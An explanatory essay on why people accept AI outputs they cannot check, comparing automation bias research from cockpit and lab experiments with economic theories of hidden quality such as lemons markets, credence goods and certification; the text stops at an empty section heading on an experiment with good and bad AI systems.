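# Why people trust AI decisions they cannot understand: automation bias and information asymmetry

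## What automation bias and information asymmetry are, and how they differ

People now take answers from AI systems on matters they cannot easily judge, such as what a rash might be, whether a contract clause binds them, or which medicines are safe to take together. Automation bias and information asymmetry are competing explanations for why so many of them accept those answers. Automation bias, an idea from research on aircraft cockpits, is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, while failing to look for available evidence against it or discounting that evidence. Information asymmetry, an idea from economics, is a situation in which the provider of a product knows more about its quality than the user can learn. The two differ in that automation bias concerns how people handle evidence, while information asymmetry concerns what evidence they can get.

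Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache. The chatbot's answer is yes, which is wrong because taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding. The leaflet in the ibuprofen box on her table has a warning about this. If she takes the pill without reading the leaflet, or reads the warning and follows the chatbot anyway, automation bias is a fair description of what happened.

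If the second medicine were instead a herbal capsule from a market stall, it would have no leaflet, and the websites she found would contradict one another. Her only sensible guide would be how often the chatbot is right about herbs, and she would have no way of finding that out. Information asymmetry explains more here than automation bias does, because the company behind the chatbot could test it on thousands of combinations with known answers, while she would see only one confident sentence.

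The two can also combine. Even with the box on the table, she does not know how often the chatbot gets drug questions wrong. If she had known that it got one in ten wrong, she might have unfolded the leaflet.

### The errors, and the trust behind them

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka divides the errors that automation bias can produce into two types. A commission error is acting on a wrong machine recommendation, as with the ibuprofen. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of a pilot flying on autopilot who misses a slow drift in altitude because no alarm sounds, even though the altimeter reading plainly doesn't match the flight plan.

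Skitka produced both errors in a single experiment. Eighty students did simplified flying tasks on a computer, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students who had only the gauges and the map. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. They knew from their instructions that the aid could fail and that the instruments, which were on the same screen, were always accurate. Students with the aid still did better over all 100 events, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for those without it.

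Overreliance, a broader term, means following AI output when it is wrong, whatever the cause. Researchers use the terms loosely. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) describe automation bias as a kind of overreliance in which people favor the machine's recommendation even when contradictory, more accurate information is available. It helps to distinguish the two because overreliance is an outcome and automation bias is only one of its causes.

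Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Even calibrated trust can lead to errors. Suppose a user would get 80 of 100 questions right alone, and a system gets 95 right, with nothing to show which five are wrong. Following the system every time leaves the user with five errors instead of twenty. Each of those five counts as overreliance, even though none reflects bad judgment. So the number of wrong answers people follow is not enough, on its own, to establish that they are biased.

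Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgment. In the example above, a user who refused all help would make fifteen extra errors. Jovchevski and colleagues note experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm err then discounted or overrode it, although it demonstrably outperformed them. Romeo and Conti treat aversion and overreliance as two forms of miscalibrated trust. Information asymmetry could plausibly contribute to either. Someone who has seen one bad answer and cannot look up the system's overall record has little else to judge it by.

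### The engine-fire study

Discussions of automation bias often begin with *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), a flight-simulator study. As Jovchevski and colleagues summarize it, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. About 75% did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

Those percentages come from only twelve two-person crews, all from one airline. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, reported the same number of crews as Segal (1994), in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*, which reanalyzed video recordings of the same flights and described the design. Four crews used a paper checklist, four used an electronic one on which they had to touch every item, and four used a more automatic version that marked items as complete when it could sense that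 they were done.

Just after takeoff from San Francisco, an "Engine Fire" warning flashed for nine seconds, with no other sign of fire. Both engines then lost performance, the right one far more than the left. One of the four crews using paper checklists mistakenly shut down the left engine, as did five of the eight crews using electronic checklists. The familiar 75% and 25% are probably three crews out of four and one out of four, although Segal gives only a combined figure for the two electronic designs.

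With so few crews, chance could explain the result. Six of the twelve shut down the wrong engine, though all twelve landed safely. If the checklist had made no difference, at most one of the four paper crews would still have been among those six about 27% of the time. Segal notes that Mosier did not do a rigorous statistical analysis of the findings. Some evidence also favors the most automatic checklist. An experienced pilot who sat in the cockpit on every flight rated the crews using it highest on communication and decision making, at 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.83 for the other electronic version and 3.88 for paper.

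Segal also describes a messier scenario than the usual retelling, with a brief warning and two ailing engines instead of a checklist that pointed to the wrong one. The study still suggests how the error came about, because crews that kept both engines running had discussed more information about the state of the aircraft. Mosier and colleagues concluded that checklists discourage crews from gathering information when they lead crews to rely on the checklist's indication of the system rather than on the system itself. The instruments showed that the right engine was in worse shape. The study is a useful illustration of automation bias, but the 75% figure should not be quoted as the rate at which the bias occurs.

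### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two ways of passing over evidence. Weak automation bias is following the machine without consulting readily accessible evidence that contradicts it, as the woman who leaves the leaflet folded does. Strong automation bias is following the machine while aware of such evidence, as the woman does who reads the warning and still takes the pill. They liken the weak form to negligence and see the strong form as deference, by which they mean treating another's judgment as more credible than one's own simply because of where it comes from.

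Both forms require contrary evidence, and this requirement is the part of the account that matters most for interpreting experiments. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction may be biased if the flight instruments visibly disagree with it, but not if nothing contradicts it, however bad the result.

Whether a case counts as automation bias then depends on what information was accessible. Jovchevski and colleagues count information as accessible if a person could recognize it as contradictory, given their best mental effort and the expertise their role calls for. Evidence that exists but would take unreasonable effort to reach does not qualify. They apply this standard to reports about Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to list potential targets. Analysts reportedly approved its output after only a few seconds in some cases. To the extent that the analysts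 had no time to verify it, Jovchevski and colleagues argue, this was wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system rather than automation bias. The same standard is fairly lenient for an ordinary chatbot user. For example, a plain-language leaflet on the table is accessible to a patient, but a pharmacology journal is not, though it may be to a hospital pharmacist.

An earlier experiment gives a rough idea of how common each form is. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated space capsule life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and eleven students followed it. The researchers had logged which readings each student opened, and they stopped the simulation at once to ask what the student had seen.

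Six of the eleven had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what the readings showed. Only one knew of the contradiction and followed the aid anyway, and he could give no clear reason. By the Delft definitions, six cases are weak and one is strong. The other four fit neither definition well, because these students checked the readings but did not take them in, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". Eleven people are too few to estimate a rate, and the contradictions in this task were unambiguous to anyone who noticed them. More ambiguous evidence might well produce more strong cases.

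An obvious objection to the idea of strong automation bias is that people who doubt their own judgment, and whose experience with the system has been good, may be reasonable to defer to it. Jovchevski and colleagues make two replies. The first is that calibration is a relation between a person's trust and the system's actual performance, so self-confidence is irrelevant. This seems too quick. Whether to follow a system depends on how good the alternative is, which for most people is their own judgment, so a realistic doubt about that judgment is relevant.

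Their second reply, which imagines a loan officer, is better. The officer thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy but is not confident. An AI scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain too few people with this sort of income but defers anyway, citing its good general record. If the decision turns out wrong, "biased" does seem the right word, despite the officer's low confidence, because the officer set aside a specific reason to doubt the system in this case. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks they cannot verify.

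### Information asymmetry and the three kinds of goods

Unlike the loan officer, most chatbot users do not know where the system is weak. The provider may know more, because it can hold test results broken down by subject and complaints from other users. The user has only the answer, which may read just as smoothly when it is wrong. This difference in knowledge is information asymmetry. Sometimes the provider does not know either, perhaps because nobody there tested the system on herbal capsules. Strictly speaking, there is then no asymmetry, although only the provider is well placed to find out.

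Economists sort products by when, if ever, a buyer can judge their quality.

- With a search good, the buyer can judge before choosing. An AI-generated illustration is one if the customer sees the finished picture before paying.
- With an experience good, the buyer finds out by using it. After a week of dictating letters to a transcription program, a user has a fair idea of how many words it gets wrong.
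- With a credence good, the buyer cannot judge quality even after use. The chatbot's answer about two medicines belongs here. If the woman takes both and feels fine, she has learned very little, because a combination can be dangerous and still do no harm most of the time. If she feels ill, the cause may be something else.

One chatbot can fall into all three classes, depending on the request and on who makes it. A user can read a draft email and judge whether it is good enough. The medicine answer is a credence good for a patient, but much less so for a pharmacist. A person who has found the chatbot excellent at emails may wrongly extend that trust to its answers about medicines, whose quality they cannot learn from experience. The market itself can suffer when buyers cannot tell good products from lemons, which are low-quality products that look the same before purchase.

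Even when a system is a credence good, users can check some of its answers. The patient will not learn how good the chatbot is at drug questions by using it, but the drug's leaflet can still show that a particular answer is wrong. Verification means checking an output against evidence that does not come from the system itself, so asking the same chatbot whether it is sure is not verification.

### Not understanding a system, and not knowing how reliable it is

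A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Opacity differs from information asymmetry, though people often confuse the two. An asymmetry requires one side to know more than the other, whereas a system can be opaque to everyone at once, including the engineers who built it.

People trust many things they do not understand, and with good reason. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody could explain how it worked until the pharmacologist John Vane did in 1971. In the meantime, doctors and patients trusted it because decades of experience had shown that it eased pain. People can also understand a system without having good grounds to trust it. A lender may be able to follow every line of a one-page points system for granting loans but not know whether it works, because nobody has compared its scores with who repaid.

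It is unclear whether opacity raises or lowers trust. Romeo and Conti report that complexity tends to lower it, because users struggle to understand what is going on. Jovchevski and colleagues list opacity among the factors that can contribute to overtrust. Both could be true of different people. Opacity prevents users from catching an error in a particular answer by checking the reasoning behind it, but the system's track record can still be a reason to trust it if users can see that record.

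Skitka tested how people choose when they know how reliable a system is, using a scenario modeled on the engine-fire study. Seventy students imagined themselves as pilots whose flight computer indicated a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. Each student decided 18 times which engine to shut down, as Skitka varied the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the average choice was 0.01. Students mostly followed whichever source was described as more reliable, and higher stakes did not change this. Some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer.

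Missing information does not fully explain these errors. In Skitka's other experiment, a flying task, students also knew that the gauges were more reliable than the aid, yet they followed the aid's wrong recommendations about two times in three. They had to check the gauges themselves, whereas the scenario put both readings in front of them. Knowing how reliable a system is seems to help people weigh two sources they can already see, but it does much less to make them look at the second one.

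### Where "bias" is the right word

The table sorts cases by whether the user had evidence within reach to check the output, and by whether the output was right.

| | The output is wrong | The output is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence within reach** | Following it is overreliance. **"Bias" is the right word** if the user did not look, or looked and discounted what was there. | Following it does no harm, whether or not the user checked. Rejecting it may be algorithm aversion. |
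| **No evidence within reach** | Following it is overreliance without automation bias. Information asymmetry may explain it, if the provider knew of the weakness. | Following it is sensible if the user has grounds to think the system reliable, and lucky otherwise. Rejecting it may be algorithm aversion. |

The habit in the top row is hard to detect because a person who never unfolds the leaflet behaves the same way whether the chatbot is right or wrong, and the habit shows only when the chatbot is wrong. Researchers therefore have to plant wrong answers to detect it, and an experiment made up largely of planted errors will make the habit look harmful, though it may do little harm in ordinary use. If the system is right 99 times in 100 and checking takes ten minutes, skipping the check is reasonable for a trivial question but not for one about warfarin.

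How easily a person can check an answer is also a matter of degree. Someone can reasonably spend two minutes reading a leaflet but not a week in a medical library, and many real cases fall between the two. An experimenter can decide in advance what participants are able to look up and which answers are false. Records of everyday use may show that a person accepted an answer, but they usually don't show whether it was correct, and they almost never show whether the person had a way to check it.

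## Psychological theories of why people stop checking

Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug and then doesn't read the leaflet may be saving effort, thinking about something else, or convinced that the chatbot knows better. Psychologists have proposed explanations of each kind, and a few others. These explanations differ on who will fail to check and when, so experiments can partly tell them apart.

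### Saving effort

One explanation is that people use the machine's answer as a heuristic, or mental shortcut. In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues attributed pilots' errors to a habit of treating the machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement" for actively looking for information and thinking it through. A pilot who wonders whether an engine is failing could compare several gauges or read one message that is nearly always right. This fits a broader view in psychology that people are "cognitive misers", who put as little mental effort into a decision as they can. Some researchers now use the term "cognitive surrender" for an extreme version, in which people adopt a chatbot's reasoning with hardly any scrutiny.

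If people stop checking because it takes effort, they should check less as checking gets harder, and most of these errors should disappear when the contrary evidence is in plain view. Both predictions have some support. Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review which found that undue trust grows as an output becomes harder to verify. Skitka ran two more scenarios like the engine-fire one, in which students saw both readings at once. In one, 69 students imagined a car whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether the engine was overheating, and in the other, 61 imagined the same disagreement at a nuclear power plant. The average choices were −0.01 and 0.04 on the same scale from −1 to +1, so again the students showed no general preference for the computer.

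These scenarios also provided a rival explanation for commission errors. In the imaginary power plant, students leaned towards the computer (0.36) when only the computer recommended an emergency shutdown, and towards the gauges (−0.38) when only the gauges showed a problem. They preferred acting to doing nothing, whichever source supported it. Decision aids usually recommend doing something, so some commission errors may reflect this preference and have little to do with machines. It can't explain omission errors, where the person does nothing.

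### Attention on other tasks

Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), put more weight on attention. They reviewed studies of complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, and found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. The operator looks at the machine less often because they are busy with something else, not necessarily because they have judged it to be right.

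On this account, errors should rise with workload and become rare when watching the machine is the person's only job. The second prediction has less support, because a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found automation bias in single tasks too, such as reading heart traces and looking for cancer on scans. Romeo and Conti conclude from the same review that mental load matters more than the number of tasks, which seems right, since reading a single scan can be demanding.

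Skitka's flying experiment also does not fit the attention explanation neatly. The students had to use a joystick to keep a moving target centered throughout, which took most of their attention. If the aid had let them shift attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than the students without an aid. The two groups' tracking did not differ significantly, and both reported trying equally hard, so it is unclear where the aided students' attention went.

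Attention explains why four students in Manzey's space-capsule experiment clicked through the checks without taking in what they looked at. Effort-saving does not explain this, because the students had not skipped the steps of checking.

### Believing that the machine knows better

The overtrust account holds that people follow a machine because they overrate its judgment relative to their own or to other evidence. In an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues summarize, most participants predicted that an automated aid would perform a task much better than a human assistant would. Although the researchers had told participants that the aid made twice as many errors as they did, explaining why it might err then raised their trust in it, perhaps because people see an explained error as an exception.

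Marketing may encourage this belief. Nyalleng Moorosi of the Distributed AI Research Institute told BrainFacts that companies have presented AI as so advanced that "people are afraid to question it" (*Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*).

If people defer to AI because they see it as an authority, the label "AI" should influence them even after they have looked at the evidence. A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, also described by Jovchevski and colleagues, comes close to testing this. Participants in a game decided whether to cooperate with another player, whose past choices they could see. Among those who had judged the other player very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when advice labeled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. Advice labeled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. Effort-saving is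 a poor explanation because the participants had already studied the record and reached a view.

### Trust learned from correct answers

People also come to trust a system because it keeps being right. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), describe trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior, and argue that trust takes the place of supervision when direct observation is impractical. They base trust on three kinds of information: how well the system performs, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. Most chatbot users know little about how the system works, so they have to base their trust mostly on its performance.

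Trust of this kind should grow over a run of correct outputs and fall after a visible mistake. Romeo and Conti report that the first failure can be particularly damaging. But trust also changes for reasons other than experience. Lee and See cite an experiment in which false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but a rumor that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect.

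A run of correct answers is a sensible reason to trust a system more, but it is weaker evidence than it feels. A system that is wrong 2% of the time will still get fifty answers in a row right about 36% of the time. More seriously, users count only the errors they notice. If a chatbot gets one medical answer in ten wrong and a user notices one in ten of those errors, the user will see about one mistake per hundred answers and may conclude that the chatbot is 99% accurate. Someone who stops checking altogether will notice even fewer errors, so their trust can keep growing.

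### Sharing responsibility with the machine

Some people may check less because they feel less responsible for the outcome. Cummings argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that a decision aid can act as a "moral buffer" that weakens its users' sense of responsibility, especially when they see the interface as a legitimate authority.

People who hand responsibility to the machine should then make more errors, and people who feel answerable should make fewer. Skitka asked 39 of the students who had used the flying aid whether it had let them "off-load" responsibility. Their answers correlated with commission errors at 0.66 and with omission errors at 0.44, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. However, the students answered after the flights, so those who had relied on the aid may have been describing what they had done.

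The experiments that tried to change people's sense of responsibility are less encouraging. Mosier and colleagues told some of the pilots in their 1998 study that they would be accountable for their performance, and this made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord did double-check more, but they may just have been more careful people. In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students flying alone with 48 pairs. The pairs were not significantly better or worse at catching errors, although the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to work through.

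People can also use a tool deliberately to protect themselves from responsibility. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about tools that predict reoffending. Many did not consider the tools particularly reliable but still preferred to use them because doing so lowered the personal and professional risks of their decisions. These people neither overtrusted the tools nor wanted to save effort.

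### Reading confident wording as a sign of accuracy

The remaining explanation applies mainly to systems that produce language. When a person answers a hard question fluently, listeners often assume that the person knows the subject. A chatbot can write just as fluently about a subject on which it is usually wrong. If readers judge chatbots the same way they judge people, a false answer should persuade more of them when it is polished and confident.

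Lee and See discuss computer "etiquette", the manners that people expect in a given role. Users may categorize a system by its manners and then infer from the category what it can do. By this reasoning, a chatbot that writes like a doctor could gain some of a doctor's credibility without the ability.

How much the wording matters probably varies between people. Lee and See cite research in which software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" appealed to people with dominant personalities, while "Perhaps you should do this" appealed to submissive ones. The research measured whether people accepted the software, not whether they noticed its mistakes, but it gives us reason to doubt that hedged wording would make every reader more careful.

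### Shortcut or overtrust?

Researchers disagree most about whether automation bias comes from saving effort or from trusting machines too much. Parasuraman and Manzey, as quoted by Jovchevski and colleagues, attribute both complacency and automation bias to people trusting too much that a system is working properly. Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues argued in 2000 that the bias comes from limits on how people process information, not from any particular belief in the machine's authority.

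They found that people who believed computers to be better decision makers made more commission errors, but the relationship was relatively weak. In their earlier work, the same belief had strongly predicted whether people would follow a computer against contrary information. They argued that the results differed because the earlier participants had all the relevant information easily available, and that when information takes work to get, vigilance and effort matter much more than beliefs about authority. This is plausible, because a person who never looks at the gauge cannot notice that it contradicts the computer.

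Skitka's flying experiment offers some further support. The aid was right 94% of the time, but students' average estimate was only about 82%. Although they underrated the aid, they usually followed it when the instruments contradicted it, which is hard to call overtrust in the usual sense.

In the same experiment, however, students who thought the aid had made them more accurate committed more commission errors, with a moderately strong correlation of 0.59. But they again gave their opinion afterwards, and the aid had made students more accurate overall. Skitka also compared errors with the students' estimates of the aid's reliability, but the text and the table of results give opposite directions for that relationship, so the comparison can't support either view.

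On balance, the shortcut account better explains why people don't check, which appears to be the more common failure in the cockpit-style experiments. Overtrust better explains why people who do check still follow the machine, as in the cooperation game. The two accounts overlap, since a shortcut appeals to people only if they think it will usually work.

### When checking pays

These theories don't establish how much people should check. Even an unbiased person would skip some checks, because checking takes time and most outputs may be right.

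Let *e* be the chance that an output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would catch the error, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong output, and *c* the cost of checking. A person who doesn't check faces an expected loss of *e* × *L*. A person who checks pays *c* every time and still suffers the errors that the check misses, for a total of *c* + *e* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is the cheaper option when

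*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

As an illustration, suppose a wrong answer would cost $500 and a check takes ten minutes of work at $30 an hour, or $5.

| Chance the output is wrong (*e*) | Chance a check catches the error (*d*) | Value of a check (*e* × *d* × $500) | Worth $5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | $8 | Yes |
| 1% | 80% | $4 | No |
| 2% | 10% (a layperson) | $1 | No |

The top two rows show that a better system makes less checking reasonable. With these figures, a competent checker should stop once the error rate falls below 1.25%. As a result, a more accurate system can lead to more uncaught errors. At an error rate of 2%, with every output checked, four errors per thousand outputs get through, while at 1%, with no checking, ten do. The user is still better off, because the total expected cost per output falls from $7 to $5.

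The layperson in the bottom row accepts the answer without checking it, as someone with automation bias would. But checking would be worth their time only if the system were wrong more than 10% of the time. So if we only count how often people check, a low ability to check can look the same as bias. Checking can also do harm, because it sometimes leads people to reject correct answers. If a check had a 1% chance of doing this, and rejecting a correct answer also cost $500, the value of the check in the top row would fall from $8 to about $3.

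The inequality also depends on who bears the loss. Suppose a clerk uses an AI system to process benefit claims and bears only a fifth of the loss from a mistake, while claimants bear the rest. In the top row, a check is then worth $1.60 to the clerk and $8 to the clerk and claimants combined, so the clerk will skip a check that is worthwhile for society. If the employer never blames staff for following the system, the clerk's share may be close to zero. The Canadian judges and lawyers who valued risk tools because the tools protected them were responding to a similar incentive.

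People don't do this arithmetic in their heads, but their behavior may roughly follow it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in images, with and without AI advice. The experts relied more on the AI under time pressure, when time for checking was harder to spare. Those with more experience and more confidence in their own estimates relied on it less, as one would expect of people who are better at catching errors. Both results fit the inequality, but they fit some of the psychological theories just as well.

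The inequality does less to excuse the students in Skitka's flying task. Checking the gauges took little effort and was likely to work, and the students thought the aid was wrong nearly one time in five. Their best defense is that pressing the wrong button in a laboratory has little consequence for a student.

The calculation also assumes that users know *e*. In the example, a competent checker has to know whether the system is wrong 1% or 2% of the time, and few users of any AI system know its error rate that precisely. A person who guesses too low will skip worthwhile checks even if they reason perfectly from the guess.

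### Why rare errors are harder to notice

So far *d* has stayed fixed while *e* changed, but in practice people get worse at spotting errors as errors become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to airport baggage screening. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When one image in a hundred contained a tool, they missed 30%. People who rarely find anything tend to give up sooner.

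Part of this is reasonable, because the same warning sign is weaker evidence of a mistake when mistakes are rare. Suppose an odd detail appears in 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If the system is wrong 20% of the time, an answer with this detail has a 67% chance of being wrong. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, the chance is only about 7%. A user of the more accurate system who ignores the detail will usually be right, but will miss most of the system's errors.

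Better accuracy therefore lowers the value of checking in two ways, because there are fewer errors to catch and the checker is less likely to catch each one. In the worked example, halving the error rate from 2% to 1% cut the value of a check from $8 to $4. If the chance of catching an error also fell from 80% to 60%, the check would be worth $3.

According to slides published by NASA, higher degrees of automation bring greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. The slides link people's poor response to failures to a loss of situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is going on around them. Automation can also remove the cues people once used to notice trouble. Lee and See quote a boiler operator, interviewed by the researcher Shoshana Zuboff, who used to judge how a boiler was running by its sound and the color of the fire, and who felt uncomfortable after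 computerization moved the job away from both.

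## Hidden quality: economic theory and market experiments

Few users know how often an AI system is wrong, though its provider may. Economists have studied markets with this kind of gap since 1970. Their central result is that buyers who realize that sellers know more than they do should become cautious. By itself, hidden quality therefore leads to too little trust and does not explain why people trust AI too much.

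### The market for lemons

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) asked why a nearly new car sells for much less than a new one. He argued that owners learn whether their car is good or a lemon, but buyers can't tell. Good cars and lemons therefore sell at the same price, which reflects the mix. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The mix then gets worse, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars drop out too.

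In Akerlof's numerical example, hidden quality stops trade entirely. Restated in dollars, the example has used cars worth between $0 and $2,000 to their present owners, spread evenly over that range, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $2,000, every owner would sell, but the average car would be worth only $1,500 to a buyer. At $1,500, the owners of the best quarter of the cars withdraw, and the average car still on offer is worth $1,125 to a buyer. At $1,125, that value falls to about $844. At any price, the average car on offer is worth only three-quarters of the price to a buyer, so nobody buys. If both sides could see each car's quality, and buyers had enough money, they could trade every car at a gain to both.

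The cost of dishonesty is larger than the amount by which sellers cheat buyers, because dishonest sellers also drive honest ones out of business. Quality also falls when buyers judge sellers as a group, because most of the reward for a good product then goes to the group rather than to the individual seller. If people judge "AI" as a single thing, a company that halves its error rate improves its competitors' reputations almost as much as its own.

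### Credence goods

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence good" for cases where the buyer may never find out the quality of what they bought, whereas the buyer of a lemon finds out after a while. A common example is a car repair, where the mechanic who diagnoses the fault also sells the remedy. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) point out in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that the customer can still worry after paying, because the mechanic may have done unnecessary work (overtreatment) or charged for work never done (overcharging). A mechanic can also undertreat, by doing a cheap repair that doesn't fix the fault.

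AI advice has features of both markets. Choosing a chatbot is a bit like buying a used car, since the products look similar, often cost the same, and come from companies that know more about them than the customer does. Using its advice is more like having the car repaired, because the user may never learn whether the answer was right, as with the question about two medicines.

The comparison with cars is imperfect because a company, unlike someone selling a car, can sell access to a good AI model to millions of people and still have it. Low prices are therefore more likely to discourage companies from spending money on reliability than to drive existing good models off the market. An AI company also doesn't usually tailor its dishonesty to each customer, as a crooked mechanic can. The nearest equivalent to undertreatment would be answering a hard question with a cheaper, weaker model and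 not telling the user.

### Why buyers should be cautious

In Akerlof's model, buyers can't tell which cars are lemons, but they know that lemons exist and that the owners of lemons are keen to sell. They pay no more than the average car on offer is worth to them, so they don't overpay on average, but buyers and sellers miss out on trades that would have benefited both.

By the same logic, people who can't tell good AI systems from bad ones should treat them all as mediocre. They would pass over some excellent systems and do more of the work themselves. Those who did use AI would still follow some wrong answers, but they would not overrate its quality.

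Information asymmetry can explain why users fail to correct a mistaken belief about an AI system's quality, but something else has to explain why they overestimate that quality and so trust the system too much.

### What turns caution into too much trust

The simplest addition is an unsuspecting buyer. In the car example, suppose buyers assume the cars on offer are a fair sample of all used cars. They expect the average car to be worth $1,500 to them and are willing to pay that much. But at that price the owners of the best cars don't sell, and the average car that buyers get is worth $1,125. Trade resumes, and buyers lose an average of $375 per car. The sellers have the same advantage in information as before, but unsuspecting buyers overpay for cars that wary buyers would not have bought.

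Sellers can encourage this mistake by choosing what to reveal. In theory, this shouldn't work when quality is easy to prove. The best seller will prove it, which makes the silent sellers look worse on average, so the next-best seller will prove it too, and so on until only the worst stays silent. Economists call this "unraveling", and it depends on buyers treating silence as a sign of low quality. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that unraveling is often incomplete, because sellers disclose selectively, bury unfavorable facts or make the information needlessly complex. When nutrition labels were voluntary, for instance, makers of healthier foods tended to use them, while makers of less healthy foods often did not.

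An AI company can easily publish only its favorable results. For example, it could test a chatbot on 20 subjects, with an average score of 80%, and publish only the five best scores, which average 94%. A wary reader would wonder about the other 15 subjects, but many readers would take 94% as typical, even though every published score is true.

Brand names can also lead to too much trust, although Akerlof saw them as a remedy for hidden quality. Customers know what to expect from a brand and can retaliate against a bad product by not buying from it again. But they can only do so if they notice that the product was bad, and someone who followed wrong advice without obvious harm may still be satisfied. Akerlof also observed that companies often attach old brand names to new products. A company that earned its reputation with a good search engine can put the same name on a medical chatbot, where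 the threat of retaliation is much weaker.

Unnoticed errors have a similar effect even without a brand, and repeated use may not help much. Erlei and colleagues summarize a 2022 experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which people struggled to judge the quality of an algorithm's predictions both before and after using it. Explanations could make this worse.

### How trust can invite cheating

So far, product quality has been fixed. If sellers can lower it once customers stop checking, trust may make the product less trustworthy. *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) models a consumer who has either a major or a minor problem and an expert who knows which it is. The expert posts a price for each treatment and recommends one. Before accepting, the consumer can pay for information about whether the recommendation is honest.

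When consumers trust the expert, they don't check, so the expert can profit by presenting minor problems as major ones. Once consumers expect this, they check more often, and cheating becomes less profitable. Some cheating persists, because if the expert never cheated, nobody would check, and cheating would become profitable again. In the simplest games of this kind, cheating settles at the rate where a check is just worth its cost.

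Kim's more surprising result is that consumers do best when checking a recommendation has a moderate cost. If checking is too expensive, they can't verify a costly recommendation and have to turn down treatments they need. If it is free, they will check whatever the treatment's price, so the expert can charge its full value. At a moderate cost, the expert has to lower the price to make checking worthwhile. Kim concludes that AI tools that offer cheap second opinions should help consumers. However, the model assumes that consumers know how informative their check is, and a second opinion from a chatbot of unknown accuracy is itself a credence good.

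Competition may reduce sellers' temptation to cut quality. *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers* (Wolitzky, 2026) models sellers who choose how good to make their product and buyers who see only a noisy sign of its quality. Buyers can't always accept a lone seller's offer, because the seller would respond by cutting quality. With more sellers, one who cuts quality is more likely to lose the customer to a rival, so buyers can safely accept weaker signs of quality. But if the signs are too noisy, nobody trades, however many sellers there are. Competition between chatbots should therefore do little to improve accuracy if users judge mainly by fluent wording, which good and bad systems share.

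In both models, consumers understand the sellers' incentives and correctly predict how much sellers will cheat. They lose some trades but do not trust too much. The cycle of trust and cheating would lead to lasting overtrust only if the cheating stayed hidden, so that consumers never became suspicious again.

### Why companies may not build the better system

*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI companies, again in a purely theoretical model. Two companies each choose between a cheap, fast system and a more reliable one that is slower and costs more to build and run. A company with the reliable system can pay for a truthful certificate, but only some users understand it. The others respond to price and speed.

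Suppose greater reliability is worth $10 a month to a typical user, and the reliable system's slowness costs that user $3 in inconvenience. The reliable system is actually better by $7. If 40% of users understand the certificate, the average user sees an advantage of 0.4 × $10 − $3, or $1. If only 20% understand it, the reliable system looks $1 worse than its rival, even at the same price.

Zhang and colleagues find that, for some development costs, both companies choose low quality even though companies and users taken together would be better off if one company built the reliable system. They call this a "quality trap". It occurs because too few users would reward a company for building the better system, even though the technology exists and no company is lying.

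The model doesn't show that real AI markets are in such a trap. It assumes the share of users who understand certificates, and its companies compete only once, so they can't build a reputation. It also assumes part of what needs explaining, which is that users ignore reliability when they can't read the certificate. Akerlof's buyers, by contrast, offer less for anything they can't verify.

### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

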